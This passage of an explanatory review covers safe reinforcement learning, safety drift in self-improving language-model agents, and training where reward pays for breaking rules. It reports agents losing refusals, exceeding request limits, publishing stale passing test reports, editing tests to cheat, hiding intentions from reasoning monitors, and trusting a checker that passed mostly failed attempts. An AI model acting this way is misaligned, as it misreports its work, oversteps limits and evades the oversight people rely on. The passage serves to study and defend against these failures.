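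| Keep a one-legged robot hopping | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

On the pole task, the shielded learner earned about four fifths less reward than CPO, but on the hill task it earned more than both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. Goodall acknowledges that the comparison favours the shield in one respect, because the other two methods start without a backup controller or a verified set of states.

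The hopping score of 1,000 is less impressive than it looks because it consists entirely of the bonus for staying upright for 1,000 steps, with nothing added for moving forward. The shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. This kept the robot within the limit but left the system unable to adapt.

PPO-Lagrangian's two scores of 0% contrast sharply with its record in CRAX, probably in large part because the standards differ. A policy that uses a little of its budget in every episode can meet an average limit without ever completing a clean run. Even researchers who aim for hard limits can't yet expect clean runs from every method. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which compares methods on harder Safety-Gymnasium tasks, treats a method as eligible for the best reward if its safety probability is at least 50%.

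### Violations during training

Goodall's 100% figures describe the end of training; the shielded system violated its limits earlier, while the Gaussian process was still poorly calibrated. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a new constrained method without a shield. The method's violation rate fell quickly and stayed low on two navigation tasks, but on two others the reported low rates came towards the end of training.

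A final policy can therefore meet a cost budget that the learner exceeded on average during training. Suppose a learner incurs a cost of 100 in each of its first 200 episodes and 20 in each of the next 800. The final policy is within a budget of 25 per episode, but the average over all 1,000 episodes is 36.

This total leaves out violations that occur during tuning. For its Lagrangian baseline, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) tried several cost limits and step sizes, then kept the combination with the fewest violations among those that solved the task. The discarded attempts do no harm in a simulator, but on a real machine each could break the limit many times.

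### Why a proved limit can still be broken

The violations are consistent with the theorems for constrained methods. As Kushwaha and colleagues present it, the guarantee for a Lagrangian method applies once the policy and the penalty have converged, and it allows any number of violations before then.

Trust-region methods are designed to stay within the cost budget at every update, but their implementations solve a simplified version of the problem. CPO, for example, treats the expected cost as a linear function of the change in the policy. Suppose the true cost after a step of size $x$ is $24 + 0.5x + 0.5x^2$. The linear estimate, $24 + 0.5x$, reaches the budget of 25 at $x = 2$, where the true cost is 27. A smaller step would reduce the error but also slow learning.

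The algorithm also must estimate the average cost from a limited number of episodes. If the true average is 27 and the standard deviation across episodes is 40, the average of 16 episodes has a standard error of 10. About 42% of the time, the estimate falls below the budget of 25 and the algorithm does not detect the violation.

A shield's proof depends more on its model. For the hopping robot, Goodall allowed an error of 1 in 10,000 at each step, which adds up to at most 10% over 1,000 steps. By the theorem, a run is therefore safe with probability at least 90% if the model is well calibrated and its predicted states closely follow a normal distribution. On one obstacle task, statistical tests rejected normality at 13 of the 21 prediction steps. Goodall considers the departures mostly negligible and suggests that the sampling method may have caused some of them. But the tests used 5,000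 samples, and an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would occur an average of 0.5 times in a sample that size. The tests therefore provide little evidence about the rare errors that the guarantee must cover.

### When the dynamics change

A model can also be accurate when training ends but become wrong later, for instance when a robot picks up a heavy load. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) tested a shield that adjusts to such changes without retraining the policy. They used two simulated robots on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks and set the cost limit to zero.

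The shield's model is a weighted sum of functions that a neural network learned in advance. As the robot moves, the shield recalculates the weights from recent observations, so its predictions adjust to the current friction or mass. When the robot is near a hazard, the policy proposes several actions, and the shield predicts where each would lead. It rejects any action that it predicts would bring the robot too close to the hazard, with a margin based on recent prediction errors. If it rejects them all, the robot takes the one with the best safety score.

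During training, the researchers varied gravity, mass, friction, damping and inertia between 0.3 and 1.7. They then tested the policies with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and with more obstacles. The shield, combined with a training term that discourages risky actions, kept violations low and rewards high. CPO and Sauté also kept violations low but earned less reward. The results of the other methods varied widely. The competing methods received the true physical values, which the shield had to infer.

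The safety check ran in full on 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task, and the whole method increased computing time per episode by about 5% to 45%. Each result comes from only three training runs. The physical values changed only between episodes, so the tests don't show how well the shield would work after a sudden failure during a task.

The accompanying theorem permits violations even though the training limit was zero. It bounds the long-run share of steps that violate the limit by

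$$\delta + \bar{\epsilon}\,(1 - \delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds the margin, and $\bar{\epsilon}$ reflects how often the shield has no action it can certify. The experiments set $\delta$ to 2%. If a certified action always exists, the bound still allows 20 violations in 1,000 steps. If $\bar{\epsilon}$ is 10%, it allows about 118.

Feng and colleagues' train shield gives a stronger guarantee, one that covers a whole run, because engineers supply the correct form of the train's equations. Kwon and colleagues' shield instead learns the form from data, and it needed 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, collected beforehand by a trained PPO policy. On a physical robot, someone would have to gather such data before the shield could provide any protection.

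### What the policy learns behind a filter

When a safety filter overrides a policy's unsafe actions, the policy can have a perfect safety record without learning to avoid danger. In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal in a small arena with one obstacle. A barrier-function filter took over the steering whenever the robot came too close.

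With the filter on, the robot learned to reach the goal. When the researchers switched it off, the policy drove through the obstacle, both in simulation and on a real four-wheeled robot. The policy's value estimates were high even inside the obstacle. During training, aiming at the obstacle had barely reduced its reward, because the filter steered the robot around it and the robot still reached the goal. Goodall's learned policies also remained unsafe without their shield.

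When a penalty for departing from the filter's advice replaced the filter, the robots learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle. Gradually reducing the filter's influence during training worked. By the end, the policy avoided the obstacle by itself and hardly ever came close enough to activate the filter. But with this method, the policy's own mistakes take effect while it is still learning, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a real robot.

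### Practice on physical robots

A physical robot can cause harm while it practices. The review by Luo and colleagues separates the risks of exploring, resetting and testing candidate updates from the risks of using an update once it is deployed. The two kinds of risk can compound. For example, a robot might crush an object during practice, leave it out of reach while resetting the scene, and then keep the attempt as useful experience because its detector missed the damage.

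Some safeguards have worked on physical robots. Recovery RL, which researchers tested in simulation and on a surgical robot, estimates the chance of a violation and hands control to a learned recovery policy when that chance is too high. In other cases, a person takes over. If a grasp starts to slip and a person completes the lift, giving the robot credit for the whole attempt can reinforce the bad grasp. The TORL-VLA system prevents this by not crediting the robot's earlier actions for success after a takeover.

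The evidence for update gates comes mostly from simulation. In one study, a robot agent that accepted every revision of its own software deteriorated within a few rounds. Another agent, which accepted only revisions that beat the current version, raised its success rate from 51% to 67%. These figures measure task performance, not damage avoided. Luo and colleagues conclude that researchers have validated existing gates, shields and monitors only in narrow settings.

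A gate also needs a reliable checker, and the faulty success checker mentioned earlier shows how one can fail without deliberate cheating. In *SEAR* (2026), an AI agent controlling a simulated robot had to build its own test of whether it had placed an object correctly. It calibrated the test on 16 attempts, three of which failed. The object did not move in any of the three failures, so a test that only detected movement could have classified all 16 attempts correctly.

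The checker went on to pass 699 attempts, of which 637 (91%) had failed. A pass also ended the attempt, so the robot didn't try another grasp in those cases. The agent then saved the checker's verdict in its memory as a fact, which carried over into every later session. The run's success rate was 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% in two similar runs. That difference may be partly chance, since SEAR also reports a gap of 20.9 points between two runs with the same setup, but the 91% error rate doesn't depend on the comparison. Independent checks of a few passed attempts would probably have exposed the problem early.

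In software, engineers could delete the checker and restore an earlier version of the agent, but they can't restore a broken gripper that way. Kushwaha and colleagues note that exceeding a robot's torque limit even once can cause irreversible damage, so an average budget is unsuitable for torque. Even the software may be hard to restore, because an old grasping policy may not work with a newer model or a replacement gripper. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend restoring compatible versions of all the components together. They also recommend setting trial limits and a way to stop the robot before anyone approves an update.

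## Whether self-training wears away safe behaviour

Violations of a language model's limits are harder to see than a robot's, which leave evidence such as a collision or a crushed object. Developers train the model to refuse requests for malware or weapons, but these refusals depend on the same weights as its other abilities. An update meant to improve its coding can therefore unintentionally weaken its refusals. Safety drift is the gradual loss of safe behaviour through updates made for other purposes.

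Two studies from late 2025 seem to disagree about how often self-training wears away safe behaviour. In September, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported safety losses in systems that changed their weights, memory or workflow, and unsafe behaviour in systems that built their own tools. It uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. In November, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards left safety intact. Its detailed results are closer to the first study's than its main finding suggests.

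### Models that trained on their own tasks

Shao and colleagues tested published models from Absolute Zero, in which a model sets and solves its own coding tasks. They used four collections of requests: HarmBench (400 harmful requests), HEx-PHI (300), SALAD-Bench (more than 21,000) and RedCode-Gen (160 requests for malicious code). The table gives percentages before and after self-training.

| Starting model | Safe replies, HarmBench | Safe replies, HEx-PHI | Safe replies, SALAD-Bench | Refusals, RedCode-Gen |
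|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

The first HarmBench drop amounts to 18 replies out of 400, and it might not have appeared with a different set of requests. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the SALAD-Bench results because that test is much larger, and every model got worse on every test. The largest loss was on malicious code, where the smaller coding model went from 50 refusals to one.

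To see when the models become less safe, the researchers repeated the self-training on two 7B models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every ten steps. The share of safe replies fell steadily. They also checked the training data for one of the coding models and found ordinary coding tasks with nothing harmful in them.

SEAgent, a computer-using agent that chooses its own practice tasks, showed a similar loss of safe behaviour. After self-training, its rate of unsafe completions on a 140-task test rose from 39.5% to 55.3%, and it often clicked on phishing websites, which it had avoided before.

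### Drift while the weights stay fixed

SE-Agent is a coding agent that learns by saving notes on strategies that worked. Shao and colleagues ran it on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds of 50 software repair tasks. With these notes in its prompt, it repaired 60% of the tasks, up from 46%. But its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the success rate of those requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of its replies were neither refusals nor successes.

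Besides containing the notes, the prompt was much longer and told the model to use past strategies to complete the current task. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether length alone could explain this kind of loss. Its agents collected memories from harmless web tasks and then received harmful tasks. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate of harmful behaviour was 48% without memories, 64% with them, and 49% when extra instructions of the same length replaced them. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the three figures were 17%, 22% and 17%. So the content of the memories, which describe how to complete tasks but not when to decline them, matters even when every memory is harmless.

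Some of the increase in unsafe behaviour, however, reflects greater competence. In a household simulation, 38.9% of the cases in which Claude changed from safe to unsafe came mainly from memories that corrected the format of its output. The agent had previously seemed safe in those cases because it was failing at the harmful tasks.

An agent can also learn a bad shortcut suddenly from its memory. In one simulated run by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent behaved well for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety score had collapsed, because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. In a larger test, the researchers gave seven models memories they had written to reward such shortcuts. In one run of 40 cases, GPT-5 took the shortcut 14 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro 39 times, although no model misbehaved without the memories.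 This is good evidence that models rely too heavily on their memories, but it can't show how often a working agent would collect memories like these.

Workflows can drift too. A program called AFlow searched for the best way to organise several calls to one model on coding problems. It settled on generating three answers and having the model pick one. Refusals of malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the selection step tended to favour detailed answers. Simple arithmetic gives almost the same figure. If each answer were a refusal with probability 0.363, independently of the others, and the selector took any real answer over a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three answers did:

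$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048.$$

Real answers to the same request aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a harmless-looking step can remove most refusals from an unchanged model.

The tool experiments are weaker evidence of drift. Agents wrote a tool for a harmless job and then reused it in a riskier one, and on average 65.5% of these attempts were unsafe. But the experiments did not compare these agents with ones that wrote new code each time, so the high rate may reflect a general tendency to write insecure code rather than an effect of reusing tools.

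*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison for three newer models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. It paired agents running the same model. One agent in each pair could save changes to its instructions, memory procedures or tools, and the other could not. The self-changing agents completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the others. The self-changing agents also behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, and the others in none.

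That zero is partly an artefact, because the researchers searched for tests on which the unchanged agent was safe and the changed one failed. Over all 3,435 candidate tests, the changed agent failed 1,105 (32%) and the unchanged one failed 833 (24%). Even this gap may be larger than in ordinary use, since the search kept revising tasks to expose failures. The failures themselves are believable. For example, one agent took a tool that removed sensitive details by default and rewrote it to do so only on request.

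### How much the repairs recovered

Shao and colleagues tried a simple fix for each kind of change. For the weights, they added a short round of safety training on 1,000 pairs of examples. For memory, they told the agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decision. For the workflow, they added an instruction to the selection step to avoid unsafe answers.

| What had changed | Measure | Before | After | With repair |
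|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Qwen2.5-7B) | Safe replies, HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals, RedCode-Gen | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals, RedCode-Gen | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Safety training recovered about 72% of the loss, but this amounts to only 13 replies. The two prompts each recovered only about a quarter. The memory prompt did not reduce the agent's performance, since it still completed 60% of its software repair tasks.

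A prompt helped much more against malicious code hidden in software from the internet. Qwen3-235B refused to package such projects as tools 7.28% of the time without the prompt, and 69.0% of the time when told to check their safety first. The model could evidently do much of the checking but usually didn't unless told to.

Another option is to add refusals to the agents' memory. Zhao and colleagues found that this largely prevented the rise in harmful behaviour, but the agents then succeeded less often on harmless tasks.

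### A bound on drift

Cho and colleagues addressed the question with a theorem about reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training subtracts a penalty from this reward, $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model.

The theorem treats a reply as the result of first choosing a path $r$, a general way of responding. Each path has a fixed probability of success, $g(r)$, and a fixed probability of being safe, $s(r)$. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each path by $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The resulting change in safety is at most

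$$\frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

where both quantities are averages under the starting model. The covariance is negative if the successful paths tend to be less safe, positive if they tend to be safer, and zero if the two are unrelated.

Suppose a model answers a prompt half the time by path A, which always succeeds, and half the time by path B, which always fails. If $\beta$ is set so that $w$ is 4 for A and 1 for B, the average of $w$ is 2.5. After training, the model uses A 80% of the time.

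If both paths are safe 90% of the time, the covariance is zero, and safety stays at 90%. Now suppose A is safe 80% of the time and B always is. Safety again starts at 90%, but the covariance is

$$(0.5 \times 0.8 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 1 \times 1) - 0.9 \times 2.5 = -0.15.$$

Dividing by 2.5 gives a loss of 6 percentage points. Calculating safety after training directly gives $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.84$, which confirms the loss. If A were the safer path, training would raise safety by the same amount.

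In the theorem, safety is protected by the lack of a link between success and harm, and the penalty matters less. Cho and colleagues trained their 7B models with $\beta = 0.0001$. At that value, the best policy in the example would use A almost always, and safety would fall to 80%. They also prove a bound that needs no information about the covariance, but here it would allow a change of 100 points, so it sets no real limit. In practice, stopping training early probably also helps, because the model never gets near the optimum.

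The theorem doesn't apply to training runs that leave out the KL penalty, because the formula for $w$ is then undefined. For example, *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve safety, with the KL coefficient set to zero.

A bigger gap between the theorem and a real model is that the theorem treats each prompt separately, as if training could change one reply without affecting the others. Maths training doesn't reward any reply to a malware request, so in theory the best policy leaves that reply unchanged. But a network uses the same weights for maths problems and malware requests, so maths training can still change the reply. Only measurement can show whether it weakens refusals.

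### What the measurements show

Cho and colleagues compared models before and after training on 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections. The rate of harmful replies fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points across six models trained by reinforcement learning. It rose by 24.75 points for two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example answers.

The averages conceal a split. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies on BeaverTails, the largest of the five collections, with 1,000 prompts.

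| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, maths | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, maths | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, maths | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, maths (GRPO) | 62.6 | 52.6 |
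| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, maths (OpenThinker) | 9.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, maths (s1.1) | 9.9 | 50.3 |

The whole improvement comes from the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already gave harmful replies most of the time. The other four got slightly worse, with harmful replies rising by an average of about 2.4 percentage points across all five collections, weighted by size. Results on a second measure, a harm score from 0 to 4, are more mixed, with the code-trained model improving and the 32B model worsening. The 32B model's harmful replies also rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, so "maintains safety" overstates its result.

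### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found Qwen2.5-7B a little less safe after reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues measured a loss of 4.5 points on HarmBench, and the data from Cho and colleagues show a loss of about 2.6 points across their five collections. The studies used different prompts but the same kind of HarmBench classifier to judge the replies, and their results are compatible.

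They also agree that supervised training does more damage. Shao and colleagues used the correct solutions from one Absolute Zero run for supervised training of the original 7B coding model. Its share of safe replies fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after self-play. This is a fairer comparison than the one between Cho and colleagues' models, which learned from different data. It is unclear why supervised training should be so much worse, since the solutions contained nothing harmful.

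The main disagreement is over malicious code, where Shao and colleagues found that refusals almost disappeared and Cho and colleagues didn't test. The theorem's condition, that success and safety are unrelated, would be most likely to fail here. Coding practice can reward a reply that contains a program but never a refusal, and the model may then also answer requests for malware with programs. This explanation is plausible but untested, and part of the fall comes from how RedCode-Gen scores replies. It counts only a clear refusal as a refusal, so a model that answers a request for a virus with useless code also loses points.

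Other differences are harder to assess. Absolute Zero rewards a model for inventing tasks as well as solving them, while Cho and colleagues' models practised on a fixed set of problems. The safety prompts also differed: one study used the models' standard chat format, and the other used a bare instruction to think step by step. Longer training seems to reduce safety more, since the share of safe replies kept falling over the 200 steps that Shao and colleagues tracked, whereas Cho and colleagues stopped their runs early. Neither study varied the penalty while holding everything else fixed, so these results don't show how much it contributes.

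The effect is much larger when the reward favours breaking a rule. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), training on task reward alone cut the share of tasks completed safely under restricted permissions from 72.9% to 25.0%. Adding a penalty for violations raised it to 91.7%.

The theorem does not apply to SE-Agent's 45-point fall, because no reinforcement learning took place. Developers could choose the training method that least damages safe behaviour and still lose most of the benefit through the agent's notes.

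### Catching drift before it does harm

Checking what an agent saves seems to work better than warning it afterwards. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that turn completed tasks into reusable skills. Each sequence of tasks included nine malicious ones and ended with three harmless ones in a fresh session, where only the saved skills remained. In 15 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method, the agent did harm during the harmless tasks. This is a harsher test than learning from benign work alone.

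The safeguard, SafeEvolve, acts twice. When the agent writes a skill, one component scores its risk and another deletes the unsafe parts but cannot add anything. When a later task needs a skill, the system ranks the candidates by usefulness minus risk and retires skills that have led to harm. On one agent, this cut harm in the fresh session from 21.3% to 4.0%. Useful work hardly changed during learning but fell in the fresh session. A second version, which tests each repaired skill on harmless tasks before accepting it, cut harm by 16 points and kept useful work within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent.

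A monitor can also read an agent's reasoning before the agent acts. The one that Das and colleagues built for Kimi K2.5 stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those from changed tools, where the agent's reasoning can be innocent even though the tool's code leaks data.

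Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a numerical alarm for drift. Their Goal Drift Index compares a model's current answer with its first one:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{format}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}}.$$

The last term tracks how the spread of recent answers has shifted. The improvement loop stops if the index passes 0.44, if an answer violates all its constraints, or if the risk of losing earlier gains becomes too high. Over up to 20 rounds on 189 tasks, Qwen3-8B's quality score rose by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in maths and 3.8% in truthfulness. There were no constraint violations in coding or maths, but there were 170 in truthfulness, more than half of them fabrications.

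Sahoo and colleagues did not test the system without its safeguards, so it is unknown how much the safeguards contributed. The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35, but stopping the loop at 0.44 would tend to keep the average low. The model also improved its answers through new prompts, with its weights unchanged, so the results are weak evidence about self-training. The index measures change of any kind, so it can rise when the model corrects a wrong answer but would barely move if the word "not" were deleted from a safety instruction.

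SAHOO is right to measure change from the starting version, which a simple update gate might not do. If a loss of 4.5 points were spread evenly over 200 updates, each update would account for about 0.02 points, too little for any practical test to detect between one version and the next. Comparing the latest version with the original makes the total loss visible, but an 80% chance of detecting it still requires about 1,400 prompts per version if the two are tested on separate samples.

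## What happens when reward pays for crossing a limit

Safety drift can happen even when the reward is unrelated to the limit. If breaking the limit earns more reward, training reinforces breaking it. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* describes hundreds of tasks in which the reward conflicts with the limit in this way, and compares what a small language model learned from them with and without a penalty for violations.

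### Tasks in which breaking a rule earns more

In one family of tasks, an agent must finish a list of computing jobs, either by running them locally or by sending them to an outside service. Its instructions limit how many requests it may send, but nothing stops it from sending more. The reward measures completed work, so an agent that exceeds its limit can do more real work and earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues' theory concerns rewards that inaccurately measure what people value, but here the reward measures the work accurately and just doesn't depend on whether the agent stayed within its limit.

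Every task has to meet two conditions. An agent that obeys the rules must be able to reach the basic goal, and the best attempt that breaks them must earn more than the best one that doesn't:

$$\max_{\tau \in C} V(\tau) < \max_{\tau \notin C} V(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is an attempt, $V(\tau)$ is its reward and $C$ is the set of attempts that obey the rules. To confirm the first condition, the task builders run a rule-abiding example through the same tools the agent will use. For the second, they run a violating example and check that it earns more than a calculated upper bound on every compliant attempt. This means they don't have to find the best compliant plan.

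A program checks the whole history of each attempt, so a violation counts even if the agent later corrects it. Switching to another account doesn't reset the allowance. Each task also has a second version that differs only in having a larger allowance, which would show whether a model had simply learned to avoid the outside service.

### What the model learned

The model was Qwen3.5-4B, and its instructions included the rules throughout training and testing. The table shows results on the outside-service tasks, with 48 attempts for each allowance. A work score of 1 means the agent completed everything.

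| Measure | Before training | Trained on task reward | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small allowance: completed without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Small allowance: violated and earned more than any compliant attempt could | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Small allowance: work done | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Large allowance: work done | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

All three versions reached the basic goal in every attempt, so in the first row they differ only in violations. Task reward made the model more capable, as the last row shows. An engineer who measured only completed work would have seen this progress but missed the violations. The penalised model also improved, without becoming overly cautious. When the allowance was large, it used more than the small allowance would have permitted in 45 of 48 attempts.

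The results were worse when the reward depended on a report. In another family of tasks, the agent repairs software and publishes test results. It can raise its score by publishing an old passing report. After training on task reward, the model broke the rules in all 48 restricted attempts, up from one before training. Its actual repair score fell from 0.93 to 0.21 even on the twin tasks with wider permissions. A model trained with the penalty never broke the rules on the restricted tasks and scored 0.81 on repairs.

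A model can learn to cross a limit for reward even when most of its training tasks contain no conflict. In one run, about 64 of the 256 different training tasks contained one. The model learned more slowly than a model trained only on conflicts. At an early stage, it committed profitable violations in 18.8% of its restricted outside-service attempts, compared with 81.3% for the other model. But after 128 updates, its rate had reached 97.9%, or 47 of 48 attempts.

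Developers' real training tasks have similar faults. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* reports that Anthropic reviewed the reinforcement learning environments it was using in 2026 and found reward hacking, broken tasks or configuration errors in more than 10% of them. Not all of those faults would reward a violation, but a quarter is not an absurdly high share to test.

### How large the penalty has to be

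The penalty in these experiments is a fixed amount $\lambda$, which training subtracts from the reward of any attempt that contains a violation. Let $V_c$ be the best reward that a compliant attempt can earn and $V_s$ the best that a violating one can earn. With the penalty, the best violation is worth $V_s - \lambda$, while $V_c$ stays the same. Compliance is therefore the better choice exactly when

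$$V_s - \lambda < V_c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \lambda > V_s - V_c.$$

Suppose the server-room controller's best plan for staying below 27 °C gets a reward of 0.6, and its best plan that overheats the room gets 0.9. A penalty of 0.2 lowers the reward for overheating to 0.7, so the controller still does better by breaking the limit. At a penalty of 0.3 the two plans are equal, and above 0.3 the controller does better by complying. The experiments used a penalty of 1, which would lower the reward for overheating to −0.1.

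This penalty applies only once per attempt, so a second violation in the same attempt adds no further penalty. A controller that has already overheated the room has no incentive to avoid overheating it again that afternoon, unless engineers penalize each violation separately.

The calculation also assumes that the check detects every violation. If it detects only a fraction $q$, overheating is worth $0.9 - q\lambda$ on average, and compliance is better only if

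$$q\lambda > V_s - V_c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{V_s - V_c}{\lambda}.$$

With a penalty of 1, overheating again earns more reward than staying within the limit once the check catches fewer than 30% of violations. At 25%, for example, overheating is worth 0.65, compared with 0.6 for staying within the limit. With a penalty of 0.5, the check has to catch more than 60% of violations to make overheating worth less. If it catches only one violation in ten, the penalty must exceed 3.

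False alarms limit how far a larger penalty can make up for a poor check. Suppose the check catches 40% of violations and also flags 10% of compliant attempts. The condition becomes $(0.4 - 0.1)\lambda > 0.3$, so the penalty must exceed 1. The best compliant plan is worth $0.6 - 0.1\lambda$, which becomes negative when the penalty exceeds 6. Above that, if doing nothing earns 0 and never triggers an alarm, it is the controller's best option.

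A bigger problem is that a check may be much better at detecting some violations than others. Suppose it catches every kind of violation except one, which it never catches and which earns 0.8. That violation earns more than the best compliant plan, however large the penalty is. A high average detection rate doesn't help, because training moves the policy towards the exception. The condition therefore has to hold separately for every violation the system could learn to commit.

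The tasks in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* come close to this ideal because a program records every relevant action and the agent's tools can't change the program. Many real violations have to be caught by a detector that sometimes makes mistakes. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built for Qwen3-8B as it solved programming problems whose tests it could sometimes edit. The detector reads the numbers the model computes internally while it writes code, and its score becomes a penalty during training. With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. The detector also stayed accurate as the model changed.

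The detector had to learn from failed attempts at cheating as well as successful ones. On problems where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful cheats scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at telling attempted shortcuts from honest work, where guessing scores 0.5. Detectors trained on all attempts scored at least 0.96. A penalty that applies only to successful cheats does not discourage a model from repeating the unsuccessful ones.

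Jiang and colleagues also warn that if training uses the judgments of a monitor that reads only visible text, the model may learn to evade that monitor. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a model trained against a monitor of its written reasoning learned to hide its intentions. Training can lower $q$ in the formula as well as the number of violations, so a drop in detected violations doesn't by itself show that the model is committing fewer of them.

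### Late penalties and unfamiliar tasks

The penalty was much less effective on a model that had already learned to break the rules. After further training with the penalty, such a model still broke them in 34 of 48 restricted outside-service attempts, compared with 44 of 48 after further training on task reward alone. The model trained with the penalty from the start broke them in 4 of 48. These figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is approximate.

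The training algorithm may be part of the reason. It is called GRPO, and it compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt in a group breaks a rule, they all lose the same amount and the penalty has no effect on which attempts training reinforces. Suppose each attempt has a 44 in 48 chance of a violation, independently of the others. In a group of eight, the chance that all of them violate is

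$$\left(\tfrac{44}{48}\right)^8 \approx 0.50,$$

so about half the groups would provide no information about how to comply.

Both kinds of training also changed how often the models broke rules on tasks they had not been trained on. In 32 new tasks, an agent had to finish some computations and publish the result with a valid test report and approval, while the owner changed the requirements partway through. The original model completed 67.2% of its attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on task reward and 89.1% for the one trained with the penalty. All three did the required work in full.

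The benefit was smaller in other tests. When the owner also withdrew permission to use an outside service and later restored it in a different form, the rates were 45.3% and 56.3%. In another test, models trained on the software-repair tasks had to allocate resources over several periods. Profitable violations fell from 45.2% with task reward to 27.4% with the penalty, but the penalised model still broke at least one rule in 39 of 62 attempts, the same number as the original model. Each comparison used only one trained model of each kind, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between training runs.

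Training a model to have good values may not remove the need for a penalty. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution with rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Halfway through the reinforcement learning, the models trained on the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model given the same reward training, but by the end the rates were about the same.

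The constitution did change how the character-trained models reasoned. They argued that their rules didn't cover the request before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. When the reward favoured cheating in coding environments instead, the character-trained models learned to cheat there too, and monitors caught fewer of their cheats than of the original model's.

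Rewarding the models for following the constitution on other prompts didn't prevent this, though it slowed the rise in harmful answers. That fits the penalty condition, which compares the rewards for obeying and breaking a rule on the same task, so rewarding good behaviour on one prompt doesn't reduce the reward for a violation on another.

### Cheating that grows into wider misconduct

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can also start misbehaving in ways that earn no reward. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a UK AI Security Institute replication by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes the original method. Anthropic's researchers told a model how to pass tests without solving the problem, either in its prompt or through specially written training documents. They then trained it by reinforcement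 learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training, where those methods worked.

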